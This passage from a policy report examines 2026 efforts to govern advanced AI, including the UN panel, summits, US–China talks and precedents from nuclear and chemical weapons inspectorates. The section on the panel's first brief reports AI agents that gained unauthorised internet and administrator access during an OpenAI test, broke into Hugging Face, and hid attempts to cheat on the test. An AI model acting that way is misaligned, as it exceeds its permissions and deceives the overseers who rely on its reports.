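The panel has 40 experts from all regions, who do not represent their governments. Its co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa of the Philippines. It publishes an annual report and shorter briefs, which the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) calls "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". The panel can therefore tell governments how dangerous a kind of AI is, but it is not supposed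 to tell them to ban it. Its annual reports also leave out military AI. A halt agency would have to cover military AI, because a superintelligence trained on an army's computers would be as dangerous as one trained by a company.

The Assembly created the panel by consensus, but the United States and Paraguay voted against appointing its members in February 2026. The appointments passed by 117 votes to 2. The panel started work despite the objection of the American delegate, who called it an overreach of the UN's mandate.

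A panel of forty experts writing reports does not cost much. The UN's Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies coordinates the panel's secretariat, which includes staff from UNESCO and the International Telecommunication Union. The UN's cash shortage and UNESCO's loss of American dues could leave the panel with less staff support. UN officials do not review or approve the panel's findings, so a government that disliked a report could not get them to soften it.

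The Global Dialogue first met in July 2026. Guterres said that 111 of the participating countries had never joined international discussions of AI, according to UA.News' *UN Secretary-General Guterres calls for discussing global AI safety rules*. Most of these countries probably have few of the data centers that a halt agency would need to inspect, but their votes in the General Assembly could help create the agency.

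Washington has been less hostile to dialogue than to the panel. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, has said that the United States supports international discussion of new technologies. But he also said that such talks "cannot be allowed to drift towards global governance", as Anews reported. The Dialogue meets that condition for now because it is only a forum for governments to talk.

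### The brief on AI agents

The panel published its first brief on September 21, 2026, about an incident that summer involving AI agents, programs that can carry out tasks on their own. During a cybersecurity test at OpenAI, agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an online platform for AI models. According to dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance*, the brief describes how about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an internal tool that OpenAI had not designed for that purpose. The agents gained internet and administrator access without permission and concealed their attempts to cheat on the test.

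The panel uses "loss of control" to mean that people can no longer reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. Bengio said researchers had long warned of three conditions for such a loss: a goal the developers did not intend, the ability to pursue that goal, and an environment that allows the system to do so. He said all three had now occurred together in a real system outside the laboratory.

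The panel's default explanation is that OpenAI overlooked basic cybersecurity, which better practice could fix. It is more concerned that present training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they have done. Better security would not solve that problem, because a more capable agent might understand the safeguards and plan around them. The brief does not predict a severe loss of control, but the panel warns that this uncertainty is no reason to assume people will stay in control. Supporters of a halt can cite the brief as evidence of the danger, since it links the incident to wider research on AI agents with unintended goals. But the safeguards it reviews come from other high-risk industries. Qinghua Lu, a panel member, gave incident reporting, independent scrutiny and layered protections as examples, which are much less restrictive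 than a ban on large training runs.

METR, a research organization that tests AI models, had published the same figures on agents and messages four weeks earlier in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026). The panel has no right to a company's records, so it depends on what the company and outside investigators release. The ISIA's inspectors could have examined the computers directly.

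In the brief, the panel also raises the possibility that keeping AI safe is turning into a collective security problem, and no longer depends only on how companies are run. At the UN, collective security is mainly the job of the Security Council, where the United States has a veto.

### Trump and Kratsios at the UN

Trump addressed the General Assembly the day after the panel published its brief. He rejected international control of AI as a "globalist scheme", according to CNA's *Trump renames AI "super intelligence," rejects international oversight* (2026). MeriTalk reported that he also dismissed warnings that AI could kill everyone, and said the United States was ahead of China "by a lot" and would stay ahead. But he said his government would monitor the technology and could use existing law enforcement powers.

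In the same speech, Trump said that the United States should replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence", or SI, because "artificial" made the technology sound fake. His administration now uses "superintelligence" for AI in general, including products already on sale, while the treaty drafts use it only for AI far beyond human ability. Under the American usage, a treaty banning superintelligence would outlaw the whole AI industry, so negotiators would need a definition that excludes that usage.

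Kratsios repeated the rejection in the Security Council on September 23. He argued that Congress should make the rules for Americans and that other countries should do the same for their own people. He listed steps the government had already taken, including testing new models with the leading companies and setting up clearinghouses to coordinate the repair of software vulnerabilities. He also said that prosperity would come from countries that adopt AI and companies that build it responsibly, and that the United States wanted its allies to share the benefits.

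The argument from self-government is persuasive for many rules, such as how a country's schools or police may use AI, but much weaker for a danger that crosses borders. Norwegian voters have no say over a training run in Texas, and Congress cannot stop one in China. Existing American measures are also a weak defense, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face escaped during a safety test at one of the companies Kratsios was relying on.

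Some American politicians want the opposite policy. In November Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of the House, called on Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban artificial superintelligence, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. She was responding to an essay by Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, who found it hard to imagine people keeping control of a vastly more capable system. Her post shows that the proposal has reached American politics, but not that Congress would support a treaty.

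### What the companies and other governments asked for

Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic spoke at the same Security Council meeting, which France convened. Amodei said that AI could be a risk to humanity as a whole, and Altman said that "we could lose control of the future to AI". Amodei asked governments to agree not to let AI build biological weapons, to find ways to verify what models can do, and to set common standards for testing, misuse and loss of control, according to AsiaOne's *Tech leaders to UN* (2026). Both men wanted to prevent any one company or country from holding all the power of AI.

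Neither Altman nor Amodei asked the Council for a halt. Their proposals would require a shared way to check models, which is part of what a halt agency would do, but would let companies keep training larger ones. Both men have a commercial reason to want common standards, which would also restrain their competitors. But both later wrote that their companies had slowed their own development, and Altman said this had put his at a real competitive disadvantage. Amodei has since proposed a legal speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors with little human help. *A Narrow Path* and the ISIA draft would ban it.

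Twenty-two countries led by Finland and Norway declared on September 21 that AI "must remain under human direction, insight and control". They called on UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene governments when AI crosses certain capability thresholds. By November, 32 states and the European Commission had signed the call, according to HeadTopics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados*.

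This proposal is closer to a halt agency than anything the UN has created so far. But agreeing to "explore" the institution would not oblige anyone to create it, and a dangerous new ability would apparently lead only to a meeting. Under the ISIA draft, the agency could order a pause in training. The ISIA would also limit the amount of computing, which inspectors can check before a model exists. This proposal uses thresholds of ability instead, and governments could confirm that a model had crossed one only by testing it after at least some of the training was complete.

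In *Statement*, Aguirre (2026) welcomed such calls on behalf of the Future of Life Institute but argued that they did not match the urgency of the problem. He wanted every country to license AI companies, make them liable for harm, halt the most dangerous work and bar rule-breaking companies from its market. Governments could begin all of this without a new agency, but most could halt development only within their own borders, where little of the most advanced work takes place.

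China spoke more warmly of the UN than the United States did. Xi Jinping has urged the UN to take a leading role in regulating AI. In the Security Council, the Chinese ambassador, Fu Cong, said countries should be free to choose their own AI technology and warned against rival blocs and "digital hegemony". He also promoted open-source models, which anyone can download and change. China's support for a UN role does not mean it would consent to inspections. Open-source models would also make a halt harder, because no inspector could find every copy that someone might train further.

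There was also little sign of Chinese support for slowing down. The Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* reports that Gao Wen, a member of China's national advisory committee on AI, told a forum in Hong Kong that "development is paramount". He would accept restrictions on systems that could exceed their design limits or rewrite their own goals, which might cover some of what a halt is meant to prevent. Gong Ke, head of a Chinese institute for AI strategy, thought that evidence and market forces should set the pace, though he favored mandatory reporting of accidents. Both men are scientists and advisers rather than the "leaders" of the headline, so their views are only indirect evidence of Beijing's policy.

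France and Britain, also permanent members of the Security Council, wanted more international regulation of AI than the United States did. The French foreign minister compared AI to the early atomic age and said the world must regulate it. His British counterpart, Ed Miliband, promised that Britain would put control of AI at the center of its G20 presidency in 2027 and seek a single set of global safety standards. The G20 has no inspectors, but it includes both the United States and China and is smaller than the UN.

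### The Bridgetown summit

Guterres spoke on November 23, 2026, at a special summit on AI safety that the UN held with Barbados in Bridgetown. He asked governments to agree within a year on a multilateral AI risk management framework "backed by independent and credible oversight", according to HeadTopics' *UN chief Guterres calls for global AI risk management framework*. The framework would include common safety measures, coordinated testing, basic transparency rules and independent evaluation of the most advanced models. He also wanted countries to report serious incidents across borders.

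This proposal is much less than a treaty. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, described it before the summit as a structure to help countries build their own safety systems. Guterres said in his opening speech that he did not assume one model would fit every country, according to WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026). The independent evaluators might one day resemble inspectors, but Guterres did not propose letting them enter a data center against a government's wishes. He also did not propose a ceiling on training, a register of chips or a penalty for countries that refuse to take part.

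Gill expected about 150 participants in person and online, including ministers from Norway and Finland, company executives, heads of national AI safety institutes and members of the scientific panel. Other UN information put the number above 250, according to Berliner Zeitung's *„Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit“*. The United States was due to send a senior diplomat, and the organizers expected Chinese experts. The newspaper found no evidence afterwards that either country had committed to the framework. The American decision to send a diplomat suggests that the administration will attend a UN meeting on AI, at least when it is not asked to sign anything.

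The organizers had not planned a negotiated agreement, and the hosts' final statement was a political appeal. Guterres sought about $3 billion in initial pledges for a fund to help poorer countries test AI and build expertise, but the statement named no donors. The target nearly equals the UN's regular budget for 2026.

The fund addresses a real problem. High-income countries have 500 teams that respond to computer incidents and low-income countries have six, according to figures that Gill cited. A poor country could learn that an AI agent had attacked its hospitals and still have no one able to stop it. Better response teams would limit the damage from AI systems but would not prevent anyone from building more dangerous ones.

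Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, wanted AI companies to pay for damage their agents caused, such as the hacking of a Barbadian bank. She also said her government should buy an AI system only if it could switch the system off. A small country could negotiate this for a product it uses, but it could not switch off the same model on the company's own computers.

Guterres said he would recommend the framework to his successor, whom the UN had not yet chosen. Nearly all of the one-year period fell within the term of that successor, who had not promised to meet the deadline.

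### Agreements outside the UN

Governments and companies also reached several agreements outside the UN in 2026.

| Arrangement | Who belongs | What binds them | Inspections |
|---|---|---|---|
| World AI Cooperation Organization | 29 states, including China and Russia | A founding agreement | None among its reported aims |
| White House Accord | Six American technology companies, with the US government | A voluntary promise | Outside auditors, with the companies' consent |
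| Paris Call for AI Security | 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders | A political commitment to principles | No inspectorate announced |
| US–China dialogue and incident channel | The two governments | Parallel public statements | None announced |

The World AI Cooperation Organization is a treaty organization outside the UN, as the proposed ISIA would be. China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed it in July 2025, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on July 16, 2026. The agreement creates an independent intergovernmental organization based in Shanghai and committed to the purposes of the UN Charter, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). Guterres attended the signing.

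Ten of the signatories are African and twelve are Asian, and the rest include Russia, Brazil, Serbia, Cuba and Venezuela, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026). Supercar Blondie, a website specializing in cars and gadgets, gives a full list in *World AI Cooperation Organization has been formed with 29 countries*, and it matches those regional totals. The list includes no member of the European Union and none of the main American allies in Asia. Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands, which make most advanced chips or the machines that produce them, are absent.

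China therefore needed only a year to bring an AI organization from proposal to signature without the United States. Recruiting members was easier than it would be for a halt agency, because the organization is meant to promote AI development as well as safety, and its reported aims do not require anyone to stop training a model. Its membership would also be a poor basis for a halt, because it includes one of the two leading AI powers but almost none of the supply chain that an inspectorate would have to watch.

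The White House Accord covers the most important AI companies. Trump signed it on September 29, 2026, with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, NDTV Profit reported in *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026). The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. The Brussels Times describes it as focused mainly on self-regulation.

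Even so, the accord would let outside auditors into American AI companies with the president's approval, which no UN body has achieved. Auditors who learned how to examine a training run could later be useful to a halt agency. For now, they would check whether a company follows its own controls, and a company could do that while training a model many times larger than the treaty drafts would allow.

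French President Emmanuel Macron hosted the summit that produced the Paris Call for AI Security. By the time of the Bridgetown meeting, 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed it. Macron argued in a video message that companies should have to accept the call's principles before selling in a country's market, dpa-AFX reported. If European governments adopted this idea, they could put pressure on American developers without asking the US government to join anything.

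Controlling market access would be useful for making products safer, but it is less suited to a halt. A company could train a prohibited model in the United States and use it only for its own research without needing a European license. Losing European customers might still deter a company that needed their money to pay for its next training run.

### The US–China dialogue

Trump prefers to discuss AI directly with Xi. After their summit in Washington in September 2026, both governments announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for telling each other about serious incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reproduces the two statements, in which the White House calls the dialogue the Super Intelligence Dialogue and China calls it the AI Dialogue. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy note in *Before the first AI crisis* (2026) that the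 summit ended without a formal agreement on AI.

The channel needs much preparation before it can work. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, explained the steps in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. Each government would first have to require its own companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one tells the other, and they would probably need technical staff. Triolo thought an AI agent breaking into computers in either country would be a likely reason for a call. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington research institute, expected the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

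A working channel could stop one government from mistaking an accident for an attack, but it would do little to prevent the accident, since the warning would come after an AI system had done something dangerous. MIRI's sketch of how its coalition could form includes an early step of this kind. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September results may be close to the most that the two governments' present relationship allows, because China believes it can still catch up.

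The White House had promised another exchange by November. On November 10, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the next meeting between Trump and Xi, in Shenzhen, would advance the dialogue. He expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). That would give officials some of the shared technical knowledge they would need to judge each other's training runs.

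Trump and Xi met on November 19 during a summit of Asian and Pacific leaders. China said Xi called for coordination to keep AI under human control, but its account describes no specific safety mechanism, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Trump repeated at the summit that he opposed global regulation. He also told Fox News that both he and Xi wanted regulations, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. The two remarks are compatible if he meant that each country should write its own rules.

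The clearest result concerned weapons. Bessent said on November 20 that the two presidents had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA points out that no written statement from the talks includes this promise. The promise would also be hard to verify, since an outside observer can't easily tell whether an officer made a decision or merely approved a computer's recommendation.

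Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department had tightened its limits on Chinese access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centers abroad. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Export controls allow the United States to slow Chinese training without limiting its own. As long as Washington thinks they work, it has less reason to accept a joint agency that would inspect both countries.

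By early December, the status of the dialogue and the incident channel was unclear. The Free Press Journal, citing the South China Morning Post, reported that Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng did not appear to have held a follow-up meeting on AI in Shenzhen. Gong urged the two governments to first agree on what counts as an AI accident and which accidents they must report. The Straits Times article *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reported that Trump and Xi were expected to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

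## Weapons treaties and inspectorates: what Washington kept and what it left

Two older organizations have inspectors, which the AI bodies and agreements of 2025 and 2026 lack. The IAEA in Vienna checks that countries do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague monitors the global ban on chemical weapons. Both are treaty organizations that have agreements with the UN. The ISIA draft borrows from both, and the ISIA's conference, council and secretariat have almost the same names as the OPCW's three organs.

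The United States still belongs to both agencies, although both ran short of money in 2026 while they waited for American dues. Since 2018 it has left several weapons agreements or stayed in them until they ended. Those agreements relied on the parties to check one another's compliance or on a bargain among a few governments.

### The IAEA

APLN's *Funding Crisis Leaves UN Nuclear Watchdog Begging for Resources*, by former Australian officials John Carlson and John Tilemann, reports that about 800 IAEA inspectors carry out almost 3,000 checks a year in some 180 countries. The IAEA's *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* puts the regular budget for 2026 at €442.1 million. Members froze the budget in cash terms, so inflation reduces what it can buy.

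The United States is the largest contributor to the IAEA's regular budget. The agency's *Scale of Assessment of Member States' Contributions towards the Regular Budget* (2025) sets the American base rate at 25%, compared with 22% at the UN. About €172 million of the budget pays for inspections. Some poorer members pay a reduced rate for these, and 32 other members make up the difference. The United States therefore owes at least €110 million.

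In 2025 Washington treated the IAEA much better than the UN itself. The State Department's *Congressional Notification Transmittal Letter* (2025), sent that September, reported that the department had paid the agency $83.4 million and would pay the remaining $33.3 million. The department planned to pay none of the $269.6 million still owed to the UN's regular budget.

The IAEA ran short of cash anyway. By May 2026 its members owed €124.2 million, nearly a third of a year's dues, according to the *EU Statement on Agenda item 2* (2026) from the European Union's diplomatic service (EEAS). The EU called the increase in unpaid dues unprecedented but did not name the debtors. The sum is larger than a full year of American dues, so the United States was probably not the only large debtor. Carlson and Tilemann blame both the United States and China, whose dues together make up 45% of the budget and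 which have increasingly paid late.

In June the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, said it could cover its operations only until mid-August. More than half the members had not paid for the year, including some of the largest contributors, according to EEAS's *EU Statement Any other business Financial situation of the IAEA* (2026). The agency was still operating in September, when its members met in Vienna. A member whose arrears reach two years of dues loses its vote, as at the UN. Carlson and Tilemann think this rule has been enough to prevent long defaults, but it does not stop a government from paying every bill many months late.

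On paper, American policy is to keep funding the IAEA. For fiscal year 2027, the administration asked Congress to cut dues to the UN and other international organizations by 79% and to support only seven of them, according to USGLC's *FY27 International Affairs Budget Analysis* (2026). The IAEA is one of the seven, which the administration says "directly advance U.S. national security, economic interests, and global stability". In October, Stricker pointed out in *Washington Reportedly Limits Funding to Key WMD Verification Agencies* (2026) that two nonproliferation agencies the administration had described in those words were nonetheless facing limits on their U.S. funding.

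Washington also makes voluntary contributions to the IAEA. OpenOMB's *Nonproliferation, antiterrorism, demining, and related programs*, a record of White House spending decisions, lists $95 million for the agency, almost as much as a year's dues. Carlson and Tilemann warn that such contributions can give donors too much influence over an agency's priorities. The ISIA draft would partly avoid this problem by funding inspections from dues and reserving voluntary contributions for safety research and help to members.

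Washington has stayed in the IAEA mainly because the agency inspects other countries, above all Iran. In November 2025, the *U.S. Statement* (2025) to the agency's board strongly supported a resolution demanding detailed reports on Iran's nuclear program. American intelligence can photograph an enrichment plant from above but cannot send someone inside to weigh the uranium. The agency's findings also persuade governments that would not accept an American claim.

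IAEA inspections place little constraint on the United States. The Non-Proliferation Treaty recognizes five nuclear-armed states and does not require them to admit inspectors. Washington has volunteered its civilian facilities for inspection but can exclude any site for national security reasons.

### The dispute over Israel in 1982

The Reagan administration nearly left the IAEA over a dispute that had little to do with the agency's inspections. In June 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a reactor near Baghdad that Iraq had placed under IAEA safeguards. Arab governments wanted the agency to punish Israel. At the General Conference in September 1982, an attempt to suspend Israel's rights failed, but delegates then voted 41 to 39 to reject the Israeli delegation's credentials, which shut it out of the meeting.

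The American delegates walked out. Washington suspended its participation, held back its money and began a review of its membership. In February 1983 the IAEA's director general, Hans Blix, confirmed that Israel remained a full member with all its rights, and the United States returned. Congress has since regularly tied voluntary funding for the agency to Israel's right to take part.

American pressure worked within five months, partly because the other members relied heavily on American money and had little at stake in the credentials vote. If a similar dispute kept a halt agency's inspectors out of American data centers for five months, a company could have time to finish a large training run.

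### The OPCW

The OPCW is much smaller. Its annual budget is €83 million, and a quarter of that was missing in November 2026, according to Deutsch's Reuters report, *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (2026). The United States owed €17 million for the year, about 20% of the budget. By October it had paid only a fifth of its share, according to Greg Koblentz, a weapons expert quoted in The Times of Israel's *Missing US payments leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (2026). If it had paid no more by November, the United States accounted for about two thirds of the gap.

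This was a sharp change from the previous year, when the State Department planned to pay the $20.7 million for the OPCW in full. Sabrina Dallafior, who became director-general in July, told members that the agency had used up an €8 million reserve. She asked every division to pause its operational work from December 1 while it revised its plans for 2027, according to TASS's *OPCW to partially suspend operations starting December 1* (2026). The pause also covered activities partly funded by donors, including missions to Syria.

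The missed dues also came at a bad time for Washington, because inspectors and the new Syrian authorities were preparing to destroy large quantities of lethal chemical weapons. Bashar al-Assad's government had hidden these weapons, and they were found after it fell in December 2024. A State Department spokesperson would not discuss specific payments but said the United States cared about both the OPCW's mission and its efficient use of money, according to HeadTopics' *OPCW事務局長が財政危機を表明 米国拠出金未納が主因* (2026). The administration still supports the OPCW in public, so it may have withheld the dues to force savings or simply been late.

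The OPCW has been useful to Washington against Russia and its allies. In 2017 Russia vetoed the renewal of a UN inquiry into who had used chemical weapons in Syria. OPCW members, who have no veto, then gave their own inspectors the power to assign blame. Russia and China opposed the OPCW's 2020 budget because it paid for this work, but members passed it by 106 votes to 19, according to Delfi's *Rusijai nepavyko užblokuoti naujo tyrimo dėl cheminių ginklų Sirijoje* (2019). The United States benefited from the same kind of majority voting that could go against it on the ISIA's council.

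### The removal of José Bustani

The OPCW's first director-general was José Bustani, a Brazilian diplomat. Members, including the United States, re-elected him unanimously in 2000. Early in 2002, the George W. Bush administration asked Brazil to recall him, and Brazil refused. In March the United States asked the OPCW's council for a vote of no confidence in him, but the motion fell short of the necessary two-thirds majority.

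Washington then called a special session of all the members. American diplomats accused Bustani of mismanaging money, damaging staff morale and pursuing ill-considered initiatives. They also signaled that the United States might withhold its dues, then 22% of the agency's budget, if he stayed. On April 22, 2002, the members dismissed him by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions. Abstentions did not count, so the motion passed even though fewer than half of the countries taking part supported it.

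Bustani believed he was removed because he was trying to bring Iraq into the chemical weapons convention, which would have sent his inspectors there while Washington was preparing the case for war. American officials denied this. The motive may never be settled, but complaints about management do not usually lead to a special session to remove an official who was unanimously re-elected two years earlier.

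In July 2003 the tribunal of the International Labour Organization, which hears employment disputes from many international bodies, ruled Bustani's dismissal unlawful. It found that letting members remove the head of an agency at will would destroy the agency's independence. The tribunal ordered the OPCW to give him his lost pay and €50,000 in damages, but he did not get his job back. The United States suffered no penalty beyond its share of the cost.

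The ISIA draft would leave its director-general open to the same treatment. It gives the director-general a four-year term, renewable once, and lets two thirds of the council end it early without listing any grounds. If a director-general ordered an American company to pause a training run, Washington could threaten to withhold its dues to seek the nine other votes it would need for a recall. Requiring proof of misconduct before a recall and letting a tribunal reinstate the official would each offer some protection.

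### Arms treaties without an agency

Under three arms control treaties, as in MIRI's proposed coalition, governments relied on their own inspectors or aircraft instead of an international staff.

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers. The two countries watched each other destroy nearly 2,700 of them. The United States later accused Russia of breaking the ban with a new missile, the 9M729, which Russia denied. American officials also complained that China was free to build as many such missiles as it liked. The United States gave notice in February 2019 and withdrew six months later.

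The INF Treaty's inspections ended in 2001, as its text required, so the American withdrawal removed the ban without ending any inspections. But with inspections over, inspectors had no right to visit a suspicious site during the dispute over Russia's 9M729 missile. An AI halt treaty would have the same weakness if its inspections expired before its limits did.

The Open Skies Treaty let more than 30 countries fly unarmed observation aircraft over each other's territory and share the photographs. Washington announced its withdrawal in May 2020 and left that November. It said Russia had restricted flights over Kaliningrad and near the Georgian border, and had used the treaty to photograph targets in the United States. Russia left in December 2021. The remaining members still fly over one another, but they can no longer observe Russia, which was the treaty's main purpose for most of them.

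New START, signed in 2010, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic nuclear warheads each. Each side could make up to 18 inspections a year. The two governments stopped inspections at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic and never resumed them. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the two governments stopped exchanging data. The treaty allowed only one extension, which Biden and Putin had already used, and it expired on February 5, 2026. Putin had offered to keep to the limits for another year, but the two governments did not agree on a replacement before the deadline.

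In testimony to the Senate that March, DiNanno (2026), the State Department's senior arms control official, argued that New START did not cover China's nuclear weapons and left the United States at an intolerable disadvantage in shorter-range systems. This is a serious objection to a treaty between two countries when a third is arming quickly, but it does not explain why having no limits on Russia would be better in the meantime.

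Verification under New START ended before the treaty did, and Russia was more to blame than the United States for the final breakdown. The treaty had no separate agency that could continue the inspections when the two governments fell out. Satellites still let each side count the other's silos and bombers, but they would be much less help to MIRI's coalition because they cannot show what a data center is computing.

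### The Iran deal

Under the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran accepted strict limits on enriching uranium in exchange for relief from sanctions. It also gave IAEA inspectors much more access than the Non-Proliferation Treaty required, including to the workshops that made its centrifuge parts. The other parties were the United States, China, France, Germany, Russia and Britain.

Trump withdrew the United States from the Iran nuclear deal in May 2018, when the IAEA was still reporting that Iran had kept to the deal's limits. He objected that many of the restrictions would expire and that the deal ignored Iran's missiles and its support for armed groups. The United States reimposed sanctions, and European governments could not make up for the business Iran lost.

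The inspectors stayed because their basic right to enter came from Iran's safeguards agreement with the IAEA. Iran began exceeding the enrichment limits in 2019. In 2021 it ended the extra monitoring that went beyond the safeguards agreement, and in 2022 it took down IAEA cameras. By mid-2025 it had more than 400 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, and the IAEA could not confirm that its nuclear program was entirely peaceful.

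Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. A year later the IAEA still had not been able to inspect the damaged facilities, according to ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to implement its monitoring responsibilities* (2026). In September 2026 Grossi told a conference that conditions had worsened and that the agency had withdrawn its inspectors. Dünya's *UAEA'dan İran uyarısı* (2026) reports that the agency had made only one inspection in Iran in over six months, at the Bushehr power plant. Grossi could no longer account for the uranium closest to weapons grade. At the same conference, the American energy secretary, Chris Wright, demanded that Iran give the agency full access.

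The American exit is only part of the explanation, because Iran's leaders chose to break the limits and obstruct the inspectors. But Washington had supplied much of what Iran received in return for the extra access, and no other party could make up the loss. Under a halt treaty, China would admit inspectors mainly in return for a halt by American companies. If the United States left, Chinese officials might still be legally bound to admit them, but they would have much less reason to.

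### Does Washington keep the bodies that constrain others?

One possible explanation for this record is that Washington keeps agreements that constrain other countries more than they constrain the United States.

| Agreement | Required of the United States | Required of others | American decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA | Inspections only at sites it offers | Compulsory inspections in most countries | Stayed, often paying late |
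| OPCW | Destruction of its whole chemical arsenal, plus inspections | The same | Stayed, with most 2026 dues unpaid in October |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty | No missiles of a certain range | The same for Russia, nothing for China | Left in 2019 |
| Open Skies | Foreign observation flights | The same | Left in 2020 |
| New START | A cap on warheads, plus inspections | The same for Russia, nothing for China | Did not replace it in 2026 |
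| Iran deal | Lifting of sanctions | Strict limits and inspections in Iran | Left in 2018 |

The IAEA fits this explanation best. The three arms treaties fit it reasonably well, since they bound the United States and Russia equally, and Washington thought it was getting too little in return. But Biden extended New START in 2021 with its terms unchanged, so who was president also mattered.

The Iran deal is an exception, because it put nearly all the physical limits and inspections on Iran, and Trump still left because he thought they were too weak. A president may therefore leave an agreement that constrains others if he believes he can get a tougher one, or would rather use sanctions and force.

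The OPCW is an exception. The United States had one of the world's two largest chemical arsenals and agreed to destroy all of it under international inspection. C&EN's *Chemical weapons agency gets budget for year ahead* (2022) reports that the US ambassador told other members at the end of 2022 that the work would finish the next year. It finished in July 2023. But in 1985, before the convention existed, Congress had already ordered the army to destroy most of these weapons. The treaty largely held the United States to that decision and required other countries to destroy their weapons too.

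Congress also restricted the inspectors in the 1998 law that put the convention into effect. The law lets the president refuse an inspection he thinks could threaten national security, and it bars inspectors from sending samples to laboratories abroad. Similar terms for AI would badly weaken the ISIA, which is supposed to receive copies of partly trained models on request. A president could describe almost any frontier data center as vital to national security. Challenge inspections offer little reassurance, because no country requested one in the convention's first 25 years.

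On balance, the record suggests the United States would not join a halt agency under its present policy. The inspections would fall heavily on American companies, and the training limits would take away a lead that Trump says he wants to keep. Washington might prefer an arrangement like the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which let five countries keep their weapons while inspectors watched the rest. But while nuclear powers can own bombs for decades without using them, the halt treaty's drafters fear a superintelligence no matter who builds it, so exempting American developers would defeat the treaty's purpose.

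The chemical weapons case suggests how this could change. Washington accepted inspectors after deciding, for its own reasons, to give up most of the weapons. It would probably also have to decide to stop building superintelligence before it accepted inspectors for that, since in none of these cases did an international inspectorate persuade Washington to give up a weapon it still wanted.

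## The Criminal Court and the nuclear test ban: treaties without American ratification

Under Bill Clinton, the United States signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996 and the Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court in 2000, but it never ratified either. Other governments went ahead without it. The Court opened in 2002 and now tries people for war crimes, while the test ban has still not entered into force 30 years after its adoption, mainly because the two treaties set different conditions for entry into force. Both treaties created organizations outside the UN, so they show what a halt agency might face if the United States never joined it.

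### Sixty ratifications

Governments adopted the Rome Statute in July 1998 by 120 votes to 7, with the United States, China and Israel among those opposed. The statute needed ratification by any 60 states to take effect. Enough had ratified by April 2002, and it took effect that July.

The Court tries individuals for genocide, war crimes, crimes against humanity and aggression. For the first three, it can try citizens of member countries wherever they acted, and anyone who acted on a member's territory, including citizens of countries that never joined. The United States wants the Court's jurisdiction limited to citizens of member countries, according to Arab News' *International Criminal Court meets under cloud of US sanctions*.

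The United States argues that a treaty cannot bind a country that has not accepted it. The Court's defenders reply that a foreigner who commits murder in Kabul is already subject to Afghan law, and that Afghanistan may hand the case to an international court. This reply is convincing for ordinary soldiers but weaker for serving presidents and prime ministers, who normally have immunity in other countries' courts.

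### The first American campaign

George W. Bush renounced Clinton's signature of the Rome Statute, the Court's founding treaty, in May 2002, citing a fear of politically motivated prosecutions. That August he signed the American Servicemembers' Protection Act. It barred most American cooperation with the Court and cut military aid to many of its members, though not to NATO countries and some other allies. It also let the president use "all means necessary and appropriate" to free an American held by the Court, so critics called it the Hague Invasion Act.

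American diplomats then asked governments to sign bilateral immunity agreements, promising never to hand an American over to the Court. About 100 agreed. Some Court members that refused lost American aid. The cuts also hurt American military cooperation with them, and Congress had repealed most of the aid restrictions by 2008. The Court kept gaining members throughout. The United States also found the Court useful at times. In 2005 it let the Security Council refer the atrocities in Darfur to the Court, and in 2023 the Biden administration shared evidence of Russian war crimes in Ukraine with the Court.

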